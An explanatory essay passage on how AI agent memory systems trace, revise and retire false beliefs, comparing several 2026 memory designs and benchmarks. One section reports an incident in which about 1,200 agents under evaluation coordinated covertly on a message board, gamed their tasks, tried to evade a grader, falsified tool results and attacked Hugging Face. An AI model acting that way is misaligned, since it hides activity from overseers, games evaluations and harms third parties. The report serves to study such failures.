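In the second experiment, other students observed both the false feedback and the explanation that it was false. Ross and colleagues found that these observers also kept their impressions of the participants' ability, so protecting one's self-esteem can't fully explain the effect. A fuller debriefing that described how impressions can outlast their evidence removed them more effectively.

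One explanation is that people quickly build other beliefs on a first impression. A student who hears that she scored well may remember that she has always been a good judge of character, and she keeps that memory after learning that the score was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. They asked some participants to write down why this might be so. Participants' beliefs about firefighters persisted after they learned that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had produced explanations.

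These experiments on people support Harman's account of how people manage their beliefs, and show a drawback of managing them that way. They don't show that language models are equally slow to give up discredited beliefs, but an agent can run into the same problem without any human psychology. The line about testing on a local copy would outlast the staging entry, much as the student's opinion of herself outlasted the score.

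### When an old memory is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured how stale entries affect an agent's performance. The comparison of 0.21 with 0.31 in the discussion of Claude's Pokémon notes comes from this paper. The agent had to choose a tool for each task, such as a program for reading a certain kind of file. Its memory stored which tool had worked for which kind of task. Partway through, the accepted tool changed without notice.

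Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40: a stable phase, light drift, a full reversal, and a return to the original conditions. Zhou and colleagues repeated this with 50 random seeds. No language model took part in these runs, and fixed rules chose the tools and scored the results. This removed random variation in a model's output, but it also meant that no model could notice something odd about an old entry. A second version used real CSV and JSON files and real software libraries.

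The system, TEPA, files each entry under a key, here the kind of task, its domain and the type of input. It counts how often later evidence has agreed with the entry (s) and disagreed with it (f), and estimates the entry's reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent outcomes under the same key and fewer than 34% of them agree with the entry. After a sudden change, the second condition is usually the one that retires an entry. An entry with ten past successes would need 25 failures before q fell below 0.3, but two failures in a window of three outcomes would be enough to retire it. A new entry needs three supporting observations before TEPA considers it. Retired entries go into an archive, where an engineer can read them but the agent doesn't normally see them.

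These were the success rates in the reversal phase.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append-only: keeps every entry in use | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Last-write-wins: overwrites after a success | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clears everything after a detected failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

An agent with append-only memory kept choosing the old tool and did about a third worse than an agent with no memory. Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when this happens. The software shows the agent a stale entry with probability ξ, and the agent follows it with probability η. Having memory is worse than having none when ξη > b, where b is the agent's gain from entries that are still correct. An agent that sees a stale entry 90% of the time and follows it 80% of the time loses 72 percentage points, which correct entries could rarely make up for.

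TEPA scored 0.950 but only 0.211 without the step that retires entries, so that step was necessary, though it may not explain the whole result. Zhou and colleagues also tested an agent that cleared its memory at the exact moment of each change, which nobody could do in practice, and it scored only 0.812. They attribute this to the weak tool-choosing program it had to fall back on. TEPA averaged two failures in 40 tasks without knowing when the change came, so it must also have settled on the new tool faster. The much cruder method of clearing everything after a failure achieved about four fifths of TEPA's gain over append-only memory.

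The test also put last-write-wins at a disadvantage, because that method replaced an entry only after the agent succeeded with another tool, and the old entry kept the agent from trying one. On an outside benchmark in which the agent reads new facts directly, last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. If someone tells the agent that staging is open again, overwriting the old line is enough.

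Retiring an entry is a disadvantage if the old fact becomes true again. TEPA's lead over append-only memory was 0.740 in the reversal phase but only 0.167 over the whole run. Since the phases are equally long, TEPA must have averaged about 2.4 percentage points worse across the other three. Most of this gap probably came from the return phase, when append-only memory still had the original tool and TEPA had to promote it again.

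A third test used changing user preferences. In the reversal phase, append-only memory fell to 0.138, while an agent with no memory scored 0.837. Zhou and colleagues used a stricter version of TEPA that tries out a new entry on three tasks before relying on it. This version scored 0.872 in that phase but was level with the no-memory agent over the full run. The agent could read the current preference from recent feedback, so at best memory could avoid lowering the score.

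TEPA depends on sorting entries under the right keys. When Zhou and colleagues scrambled 20% of the keys, its score in the reversal phase fell from 0.950 to 0.777. It also scored only 0.040 on questions that required combining several facts. On a very long record, it answered no questions correctly, while append-only memory scored 0.350. Those last tests had between 20 and 100 questions each.

The staging entry would be difficult for TEPA, which detects stale entries through failures. The agents in the experiment kept using the wrong tool and failing, whereas Thursday's agent never tries a write. Even if someone sent a write and TEPA retired "staging rejects writes", the line about testing on a local copy would probably be under another key, so TEPA would leave it active. Doyle's system would withdraw it.

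### What Kumiho proves and what it tests

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Young Bin Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a memory system with formal guarantees taken from AGM theory. Kumiho stores entries as a graph. Every change creates a new version and leaves the old one intact, and a movable tag marks the current version. If a client who liked warm colours now prefers cool ones, the system adds the new preference, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the tag. An agent must request the old preference to see it.

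Kumiho also links conclusions to others they depend on, which makes it more like a TMS than TEPA is. When an entry changes, the software can follow these links and list the conclusions that may need review. If the line about the local copy had a link to the line about staging, it would appear on that list.

Park claims to prove that revision in Kumiho satisfies five AGM postulates, K∗2 to K∗6. Among other things, these require that a revision accept the new belief, stay consistent, and keep all existing beliefs if none conflict with it. He also claims to prove that revision satisfies Relevance and Core-Retainment, which prevent a system from discarding entries that had no part in the conflict. He leaves open whether it satisfies K∗7 and K∗8, which concern revising by two beliefs at once.

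He rejects another AGM condition, Recovery, because every old version remains in the graph. Recovery requires an agent that gives up a belief and later accepts it again to get back everything it lost. This can go wrong in an ordinary case. Suppose the agent believes that staging is read-only until an audit ends, and therefore that staging rejects writes. It then gives up both beliefs. A month later it learns that staging is rejecting writes because the disk is full. Recovery would also bring back the belief about the audit, although nobody has mentioned an audit.

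The proofs apply to a deliberately simple logic in which each belief is a statement about particular things, such as "staging – accepts writes – no". The logic can't express a general rule like "every database is read-only during an audit". The paper also reports that the software behaved as the theory specifies in all 49 test scenarios, which included rapid revisions and long chains of dependencies. These are the developer's own tests, and passing them doesn't prove that the software always follows the theory.

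The postulates also don't protect the memory from false entries. The Success postulate requires the system to accept every new belief it receives. If Monday's agent submits "staging rejects writes" after one timeout, a system that satisfies Success has to store it and remove any earlier entry that correctly recorded staging as open. AGM theory describes how to revise existing beliefs once the agent has decided to accept a new one.

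Park goes further than this when he explains why Kumiho correctly declined to answer 97.5% of 446 trick questions from LoCoMo. He attributes the result to belief revision and writes that the memory contains no fabricated information. Kumiho may well be good at identifying questions it can't answer, but the proofs don't explain why, and the postulates don't guarantee a memory free of fabrication. A language model still has to turn the conversation into entries, and Liu and Zhao found that about a fifth of the entries models wrote from LoCoMo conversations lacked support.

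Kumiho scored 93.3% on a harder version of LoCoMo, but the benchmark's creators got results in the mid-80s when they repeated the test. Park credits both sets of LoCoMo results to three search and summary features, including one that stores imagined future situations in which an entry might be useful. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the system handles a belief that has become false.

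### Why a language model's entries have no exact justifications

A developer could add in-lists and out-lists to the entries in an agent's memory file today. The software for relabelling entries is more than forty years old and would run instantly on a few hundred of them, but filling in the lists would be difficult.

Doyle's problem solver applied explicit rules, so it could report which beliefs went into each conclusion. A language model produces "the staging database rejects writes" from everything in its context and training, and no step in the computation marks the timeout as the premise. A developer can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may not describe how the model reached the conclusion. Some of the support, such as the model's general knowledge of how databases fail, isn't in any entry that a justification could cite.

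The out-list is even harder to record. The conclusion about staging fails if the network was slow, another process had locked the table, the password had expired, a firewall blocked the port, or the agent had typed the wrong address. A programmer who writes a rule chooses a short list of exceptions and knows what the rule leaves out, but a model that jumps to a plausible conclusion hasn't considered most of the possible exceptions, so it has no list to record.

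A TMS also needs a way to identify sentences that express the same belief. De Kleer calls this crucial and leaves it to the problem solver. "Staging is read-only", "don't write to staging" and "writes to staging fail" might be three wordings of one belief, or the last might describe a temporary fault. If the software gives each sentence its own node, withdrawing one leaves the others in force. TEPA's keys raise the same problem, which did not arise in its experiments because the tasks had a fixed structure.

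A cruder method is for software to record which entries were in the context when the agent wrote a new one, without asking the model anything. If one of those entries later proves false, the new entry becomes suspect. But if an agent loads a 200-line index at the start of every session, each note would have 200 possible sources, and correcting one line would cast doubt on every note written while that line was in the index. Asking the model to pick out the few entries it used would shorten the list, but the model might omit one that mattered.

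With dependencies this uncertain, automatic deletion would destroy many good entries. It makes more sense to recheck an entry when one of its links breaks. For "tests must run on a local copy", the check might be a single write to staging.

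## Beliefs passed between agents, from a simulated town to a shared message board

Although a language model can't report the exact justification for a conclusion, a developer can ask it to cite the memory entries it relied on. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) did this in a simulated town called Smallville, where 25 agents went to work, talked to one another and remembered what they saw and heard. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, so the experiment is weak evidence of what agents can do now. It is still a clear example of how to trace a belief back to an observation, within one agent and from one agent to another.

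### Conclusions with numbered reasons

Each agent had a memory stream, a complete list of its experiences in plain English. Every record included its creation time and the time the agent last retrieved it. From these records the agent drew more general conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections.

1. The model rates each new event from 1 to 10 for importance. When the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the agent reflects. This happened two or three times per simulated day.
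2. The model reads the 100 latest records and proposes three questions that they could answer, such as what a student named Klaus Mueller is passionate about.
3. Software searches the stream for records that bear on each question.
4. The model reads these records as a numbered list, writes five conclusions, and gives the numbers of the records behind each one.
5. Software saves each conclusion in the stream with pointers to the cited records.

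In one case the model concluded that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification, and cited records 1, 2, 8 and 15. Record 2 was itself an earlier reflection, that he enjoyed reading a book on the subject. A reader could follow its citations in turn until every branch ended in something the agent had observed.

If Monday's agent had worked this way, its entry might have been "the staging database rejects writes (because of 14)", with record 14 reading "a write to staging timed out after thirty seconds". Anyone who followed the pointer would notice that one timeout doesn't show that the database rejects writes. The stream would also still contain record 14, however old it was.

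But the model wrote each conclusion and its citations in the same answer, so it could cite records that fitted the conclusion instead of those that led to it. The citations help a reader judge whether the records support a conclusion, but they are weaker evidence of how the model reached it. The design also lacked the main function of a truth maintenance system, since Park and colleagues describe no step that withdraws a reflection when a record it relies on proves false.

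### How news of a party spread

At the start, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. No other agent knew about the party or the candidacy. After two simulated days, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both.

| News | Agents who knew at the start | Agents who knew after two days |
|---|---|---|
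| Sam's candidacy | 1 | 8 |
| Isabella's party | 1 | 13 |

A language model can answer yes to a question about news it was never given. For every agent that said yes, the researchers therefore searched its memory stream for the conversation that had supplied the news, and they found one each time. The check was warranted, because when they asked agents which of their neighbours they knew, 6 of 453 answers were invented.

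This method checks where an agent heard a piece of news, but it can't always determine which conversation led to the agent's answer, because the agent may have heard the same news twice. Sam told Tom about his candidacy, and Tom later discussed it with John, who had heard about it from someone else. The researchers could find both conversations in Tom's memory and still not know which one his answer depended on.

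The check also covered only whether an agent knew the news, not the details it added. Isabella confirmed that Sam was running, then said he would make an announcement the next day, though she and Sam had never discussed one. If she had told a neighbour the same thing, the neighbour's memory would contain a real conversation about the announcement, and the claim would pass the check. To find the error, the researchers would have had to trace the claim back to Isabella's memories.

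Tom remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The conversation in which he heard about the party was in his memory stream, but the search had not retrieved it. The search returned his plan without the belief it depended on, much as the line about testing on a local copy could remain after the staging entry was gone.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

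In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents told one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

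Agents had exchanged notes before. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note in May asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents soon found such notes and wrote their own. Some OpenAI staff noticed this in May and June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board and its significance.

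The most influential false claim on the board was about the scorer, the program that would grade the agents' work. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they quickly found a shortcut to the expected answers. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this. The agent that founded the board passed the claim to a successor with a much larger budget, which organised hundreds of other agents around the claim. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board was aimed at getting around this nonexistent check. Wijk and colleagues think that the attack itself was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

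The claim could be traced to its source but was poorly supported, since a paper about a benchmark doesn't show how OpenAI had configured it. An agent could test the claim only by submitting an answer, which ended its run before it could tell the others the result. Some agents set up automatic messages to report back after they had submitted. Of the messages the investigators traced, the most successful revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

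Agents on the board did better with claims that others could check. The system sometimes reset an agent's working environment, and the agents wanted to know when the next reset would happen. One theory was that a shortage of computer memory caused the resets, until other agents reported resets without any shortage. With very little evidence, one agent announced a time for the next wave of resets, and others soon refuted the claim. Another agent measured the interval between two large waves, assumed it would repeat, and persuaded others to hurry, but no wave came at the predicted time.

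Claims could also grow stronger without new evidence. One agent tried an experiment that might crash its own run, then stopped posting. Over the next ten minutes, other agents went from describing the crash as "likely permanent" to "confirmed permanent". They were relying on its silence, as Monday's agent relied on a timeout. This time they were probably right, because the agent's transcript ends just after the experiment.

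Readers also couldn't be sure who had written a message. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered a response it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages, which can confirm who made a claim but not whether the claim is true.

### What investigators could reconstruct

Like an entry in a memory file, a message on the board stated a claim without showing how the agent had reached it. Wijk and colleagues needed the transcripts to find that out. They sampled 100 messages and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 messages to the exact action that posted them and six more to an agent but not to an action. They could not trace the last one.

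An earlier attempt shows how much this depended on having nearly all the transcripts. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285, chosen for signs of the attack. The investigators identified the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack from that set, and OpenAI identified six after a more detailed search. The meaning of the messages was also uncertain. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until the fuller set showed that it was an agent's name.

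They also needed the order of events to say who had told whom. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the investigators estimated times from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the test favoured stretches with many known times. The estimates are good enough to follow most conversations, but they can't always show which of two agents had an idea first.

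Parts of the record were missing or false. Resets erased an estimated 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. One agent found its own messages on the board and didn't remember sending them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. A transcript is good evidence of what a tool returned only if the agent couldn't alter it.

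Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine why several agents thought Hugging Face might host the programs they were being tested on, or whether the agents had any good reason to think so. Another large project depended on an assumption about where a server would fetch its files. The investigators had no time to check this assumption, but thought it might be completely unfounded. They had only six days at OpenAI, so a longer investigation might have found more in the same logs.

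The investigators also relied on claims from agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the material, and it produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they couldn't verify every anecdote in their report.

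### One timeout, five reports

The agent that founded the board later saw how many others were using it and concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think the agent failed to see how much its own example had inspired the others.

Sometimes agents had the same idea independently. Two of them created personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the investigators believe neither copied the other. Another agent later inspected an existing mailbox and copied it openly. The finished mailboxes looked much alike, so the investigators could tell invention from copying only by reading what each agent had seen beforehand.

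The difference matters when an agent decides how much to believe. Let R be the claim that staging rejects writes and E the timeout on Monday. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

L = P(E | R) / P(E | not R),

which is how many times more probable the timeout is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, multiply the odds by L. Suppose L is 3 and the agent starts with even odds. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

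Now suppose five agents share a memory store. Agent A sees the timeout and writes a note, and the others write their own notes after reading A's or each other's. On Friday a sixth agent finds all five notes. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 five times and gets 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

It should still believe the claim at only 75%. B, C, D and E would have written the same notes whether the claim was true or false, so each note has a likelihood ratio of 1. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on recommender systems built from several agents, describes this kind of copying in its definition of error propagation, in which one agent's message is invalid and the next agent's message depends entirely on it. A message that depends entirely on an earlier one can't add evidence, even if a different agent wrote it.

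An origin record prevents the mistake if every note carries the identifier of the observation it came from.

| Agent | Note | Immediate source | Original observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staging rejects writes | Its own attempt | M1 |
| B | No writes to staging | A's note | M1 |
| C | Staging is read-only | B's note | M1 |
| D | Staging is closed, use a local copy | A's note | M1 |
| E | Writes to staging fail | C's note | M1 |

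The sixth agent counts observations instead of notes, so it finds only M1 and stops at 75%. The record also lets A recognise M1 as its own attempt. Otherwise, A might read E's note on Friday as confirmation of its own guess, which is the kind of circular support that Doyle's system rejected.

Naming only the immediate source in each note isn't enough, because the sixth agent would have to follow E to C, C to B and B to A, and one deleted note would break the chain. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists "provenance collapse" among the failures of shared stores. Its test software follows chains of derived entries through a commercial memory service. It also checks whether the service retires outdated facts and how soon other agents can see new ones. In the staging example, the simplest protection would be to have software copy M1 to every new note.

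Even separate observations can share a cause. Suppose a write to staging always times out if the database rejects writes, and otherwise times out only when the network is faulty, which happens on one morning in three. One timeout has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 1/3, or 3, in favor of the database rejecting writes. If two agents try on the same Monday morning and any network fault lasts all morning, their two timeouts together still have a ratio of 3. If one tries on Monday and the other on Wednesday, and network faults on the two days are independent, the combined ratio is 9, which raises a 50% prior probability to 90%. The origin record therefore needs the time and conditions of each attempt as well as an identifier.

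The claim about the scorer also had a shared cause, since about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same research model. A hundred copies of a model can misread a paper in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

An agent that repeats a claim adds evidence if it checks the claim first and would be less likely to repeat a false one. On the board, one agent proposed a shortcut to the expected answers, and another added new evidence by comparing the shortcut's result with a real answer before confirming it. But a check can add very little evidence. Liu and Zhao's most selective checker accepted so many unsupported entries that its approval gives only about a 1.6-fold increase in the odds that an entry is supported. That would raise a 75% probability to about 83%, far less than a second successful test could.

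### Bias without a false entry

Errors can also pass between agents through records that are individually accurate. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studies agents scored by an evaluator, such as a person or another model. If the evaluator prefers long answers, the agent learns to write them, and the software saves its experiences in a shared store. A later agent that retrieves those experiences also starts to write long answers, even though its own evaluator is unbiased.

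The paper separates two possible routes for the bias, the content of the stored experiences and how the system chooses which ones to retrieve. Most of the bias came through the content, so improving retrieval alone would leave most of it in place. The effect did not occur in every system tested, and the paper concludes that it isn't a universal property of agents. But Ding and colleagues, whose survey covers this research, report that it found no safe level of contamination, even with an idealised consolidation step.

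This kind of error is hard to audit. An engineer who traces each experience to its source will find a real session in which a long answer received a high score. No entry is false, so a checker that compares entries with their histories will not reject any of them. To find the error, the engineer would have to know which evaluator gave the scores and compare its scores with other evaluators' scores. An origin record for a stored success should name the evaluator that judged it a success.

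Park and colleagues saw a milder influence in Smallville. Other agents kept suggesting activities for Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Her answer could have come from many polite conversations in which no one said anything false.

### Planted entries

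Some false entries are planted deliberately. Park and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone might persuade an agent to remember an event that never happened. Later studies have mostly measured how far planted material spreads and whether agents use it, rather than how long it lasts. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which harmful content spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate memories. In the HaluMem tests, memory systems differed widely in how many planted statements they stored. How long a planted entry survives will depend partly on the store's rules. In Codex, for example, it could last a long time if agents kept citing it.

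An investigator can't tell a planted entry from an honest mistake by its wording. The name of the agent that wrote it may not help either, because that agent could have copied it in good faith from a web page, a user's message or another agent's note. The record should show how and when the claim first entered the store, and which account or session was responsible. It should also show every entry that agents derived from the claim and every action they took after reading it. Otherwise, someone who deletes the original may leave paraphrases behind, and the next agent may take them for independent confirmation.

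## Memory systems that keep their sources

Software can trace an entry back to its first appearance, and forward to everything agents derived from it, only if it records each step consistently. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records. Several memory systems from 2026 keep similar records. Their developers have mostly tested whether the systems answer questions correctly, and much less often whether an entry's recorded source supports it.

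### A full record for the staging entry

In PROV, an entity is a thing such as a document or a memory entry, and an activity is a step that uses or generates entities. An agent is responsible for an activity and can be a person, a company or an AI agent. PROV's relations record which entities an activity used or generated, which earlier entity a new one derives from or revises, and when an entity stopped being valid.

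Suppose Monday's agent first noted only the timeout, then rewrote the note at 17:00, after its software had compacted the session. A full record of the second version might look like this.

| Field | Content | PROV relation | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | "The staging database rejects writes", version 2 | The entity itself | The statement under audit |
| Source passages | 5 October 2026, step 212: one write to the customer table, no reply after 30 seconds | Derivation | Origin; also the material for judging support |
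| Writing step | Step 347, which used the 15:00 summary and the memory index | Generation and use | Origin; also the set-up for a rerun to test cause |
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5, with version 18 of the project's instructions | Responsible agent | Cause, since a rerun needs the same model |
| Time | Timeout at 11:00, entry at 17:00 | Time of generation | Origin |
| Confidence | 0.6, the model's own estimate | None | Support, but only as the model's opinion |
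| Earlier version | "One write to staging timed out", 11:05 | Revision | Origin of the wording |
| Entries derived from it | "Tests must run on a local copy"; "the release needs a separate load test" | Derivation, followed forwards | Origin of those two entries |

The earlier version was accurate, so an engineer can see that the model introduced the mistake at step 347, while working from the summary. The engineer could not have learned either fact from a record with only the source passage.

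PROV can record that the entry derives from the timeout, but it has no relation for support, so it can't record whether a timeout justifies the word "rejects". *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, therefore adds relations for support and contradiction. It also distinguishes links that software logged, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared itself. Software can log the writing step, the model version and the time, but the model usually declares the source passages itself, and Liu and Zhao found that such citations are often incomplete.

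A more detailed log cannot show whether a source supports a stored belief, which someone has to judge, or whether it caused the belief, which takes a rerun to test. The survey therefore recommends that developers log at the level of steps and spend the rest of their auditing budget on being able to replay sessions and on a procedure for judging support.

### Evidence stored before claims

An agent that stores only its conclusions can't recover a detail it left out of them. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that saves each incoming message as evidence before any model interprets it. Ordinary software marks the dates, names, amounts and version numbers in the message. A language model then proposes facts, and each fact that passes a check keeps a link to its evidence. Joshi treats these facts as an index to the evidence. If the model misses something or gets it wrong, it can go back to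 the original message and try again.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, present a stricter structure, MemIR. They use the term provenance-role collapse for what happens when a system stores quotations, guesses and search labels as the same kind of text, so that a later reader can't tell what someone said from what a model concluded. MemIR cuts a conversation into verbatim passages, which it calls spans. A model then writes cues, such as names, times and topics, that help with searching, and claims, which are the only items that count as facts. Each cue or claim x has to name at least one span:

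∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S,

where S is the set of all spans and sup(x) is the set of spans given as grounds for x. The claim "the staging database rejects writes" would have to point to the span with the timeout. That would satisfy the condition, because it requires a pointer to a real passage and doesn't test whether the passage justifies the claim.

When a search finds a span, MemIR passes it to the answering model only together with a claim that cites it. This keeps a stray remark from being treated as a fact. But if no claim mentions a detail, the agent can't use it, even though an engineer could still find it in the store. Eywa is more permissive. For questions that need exact wording, a list or a count, it also searches the original messages and can add up to six short excerpts.

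### Checking an entry's words against its source

Eywa checks each proposed fact in four ways. The fact's wording must overlap with the source's, exact values such as dates must match, its subject must appear in the source or among known names, and any negation or uncertainty must be preserved. In an audit of 132 proposed facts, these checks rejected 11, mostly because they overlapped too little with the source or contained invented values. The rejection rate doesn't show how many bad facts passed or how many good ones failed. Finding that out would require judging all 132.

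The exact checks also rarely apply. In the audit, 67.4% of the proposed facts contained no date, amount or similar value, and in the main test on LoCoMo only 59 of 2,541 stored facts contained one. The staging entry has no such value either, so Eywa would have to rely on its looser checks.

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, use a simpler rule that needs no language model. Each proposed update must quote a passage that really occurs in the source. Every word of the new value must also appear in that passage in the same order:

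T(v) ⪯ T(e).

Here T(v) is the list of content words in the value, T(e) is the list for the quoted evidence, and T(v) ⪯ T(e) means that deleting words from T(e) can produce T(v). With Monday's timeout as the evidence, MemTxn would not store "rejects writes", because the word "rejects" doesn't occur in that evidence, but it would store "no reply after 30 seconds".

In a test on material from 12 conversations, MemTxn accepted all 60 genuine updates and rejected all 179 corrupted ones. A check by a Qwen language model accepted 72 of the corrupted updates. Cui and colleagues had corrupted the updates by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting words from outside the source, all of which break MemTxn's rule. The perfect score therefore shows that MemTxn applies its rule correctly, but planted errors are again a poor guide to the mistakes models make on their own.

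One such mistake is leaving words out, which the rule always allows. If the passage reads "staging may be read-only", the value "staging read-only" passes. If it reads "the administrator has not closed staging", the value "administrator closed staging" passes too. The rule can also reject a sound inference. Forty permission errors are good evidence that the database rejects writes, but the error messages may not contain those words.

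### Answers that cite only what the agent opened

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, put their main safeguard at the point where an agent reads from memory. The system keeps a timeline of events, a graph that connects people and projects, and a set of curated notes. Every item x carries the record

π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩.

The first part, o(x), labels the item's origin, for example as dialogue, a document or an inference. The second, t(x), is its fixed creation time. The third, ev(x), points back to the original material, sometimes through a summary. With this record, the staging entry could at least be labeled "inference", which might prompt Thursday's agent to test it.

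An answer is citation-locked if the agent cites only items it opened while looking for the answer, and each claim in the answer is supported by at least one cited item. If the agent can't meet both conditions, it has to decline to answer.

Software can enforce the first condition by preventing the agent from citing items it hasn't opened. The second depends on what the items mean, which a model may misjudge. Zhu and Wu go too far when they write that citation-locking structurally excludes fabrication, because an agent could cite a note about the new job and the move to Boston and still claim, without support, that one caused the other. Read literally, the definition also rules out valid conclusions that need two items together, because neither item supports them alone.

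An answer can meet both conditions and still be false. If a user asks whether staging accepts writes, the agent can open Monday's entry, cite it and answer no. An engineer who doubts the answer can follow the pointer to the timeout, but the lock only requires the agent to open the entry.

### Undoing an update

Changing one entry can require updating several database records, including the text, the marker for the current version and the history of changes. If the program fails halfway, the store may be left with a mix of old and new records. MemTxn keeps every version of an entry and a map of which versions are active. It saves the map before an update and restores the whole map if something goes wrong.

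Cui and colleagues deliberately damaged stores built from 68 conversation histories. In the hardest setting, with 64 active entries and 16 affected, MemTxn restored the earlier state in all 272 runs. A simpler method, which restored only the entry the agent had meant to change, failed in all 136 runs where the fault left the update incomplete or the history inconsistent.

These runs began after the fault had been detected. Monday's entry causes no fault in the database, and an engineer might not discover the mistake until Friday. Restoring Monday morning's map would then remove a week of good entries along with the bad one. It would be better to withdraw the staging entry and review the entries derived from it, as a truth maintenance system does.

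*MemTX* (2026), a different system with a similar name, was tested on cascading rollbacks. Its recall on rollbacks, presumably the share of necessary withdrawals it made, ranged from 0.959 to 1 across five language models. One of the eight methods it was compared with did equally well, and a shared memory called Collaborative Memory scored 0.833.

### Overwriting the past or keeping it

A link to a source is useful only while the source exists. Zhu and Wu compare their system with ten others and report that several delete information an auditor would need. They say Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them, so nobody can trace a fact to its source or extract it again. Mem0 replaces outdated values without keeping a history, and Mastra's memory deletes old observations when it rewrites its log. Zep marks an outdated relation as invalid but keeps it. Zhu and Wu are describing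 their competitors, and Joshi's comparison lists Mem0's provenance as not publicly specified. A developer should therefore check a product's current documentation before relying on either account.

If the administrator reopens staging and the memory system replaces "rejects writes" with "accepts writes", the agent will have the right information. But an engineer who asks in December why the agent tested on a local copy in October would find no sign that it once believed staging rejected writes.

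Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service that stores messages word for word alongside the entries extracted from them, and searches both. When a new fact replaces an old one, the service keeps the old version and marks it as superseded. The description doesn't mention a link from an entry to its source messages, so an engineer might have to find them with a text search.

Cloudflare computes each message's identifier from its content and session, so that sending the same message twice doesn't create a duplicate. This would stop a repeated upload of Monday's timeout from looking like a second timeout. But if the identifier depends on nothing else, forty identical permission errors in one session would also be stored as one message. A developer could prevent this by including the time or step number in each message.

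### What the benchmark scores measure

All four systems performed well on question-answering tests. LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories, including some that an agent should decline to answer. BEAM-100K uses histories of about 100,000 tokens. FactConsolidation gives the agent conflicting facts, and the latest counts as correct.

| System | Benchmark | Score | Best other system in the paper |
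|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero Memory | LongMemEval | 95.60% | 94.87% |
| Agent Zero Memory | LoCoMo | 93.60% | 92.50% |
| Eywa | LoCoMo | 90.19% | 93.00%, under different conditions |
| Eywa | LongMemEval-S | 88.2% | None |
| MemIR | BEAM-100K | 48.26 | 40.68 |
| MemTxn, with GPT-5.4 | FactConsolidation | 49.31 | 42.37 |

None of these scores measures traceability, because an agent can answer correctly or incorrectly whether or not the links from its memory entries to their sources work.

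Agent Zero Memory's lead on LongMemEval is fewer than four questions. Zhu and Wu ran each test once and took the rival scores from other developers' reports. They didn't test the system without citation-locking, so that feature's contribution is unknown. They argue that the quality comes from the memory and not the model, because eight models scored within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo, however, scores ranged from 81.1% to 93.6% with the same memory design.

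Jin and colleagues have better evidence that structure helps with answers. On LoCoMo, when they used GPT-4.1-mini, MemIR got the highest scores from an automated judge on three of four question types. On the fourth, questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2% and trailed some rivals, the best of which scored 74.8%. Jin and colleagues did not report how often the spans attached to a claim supported it.

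FactConsolidation can reward a false answer. In one example, the memory first gives the film director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as French and later as Malaysian. Cui and colleagues count "Malaysia" as correct because it came last. This is a fair test of whether a system follows its rule for updates, but a real agent could replace a true entry with a false one in the same way.

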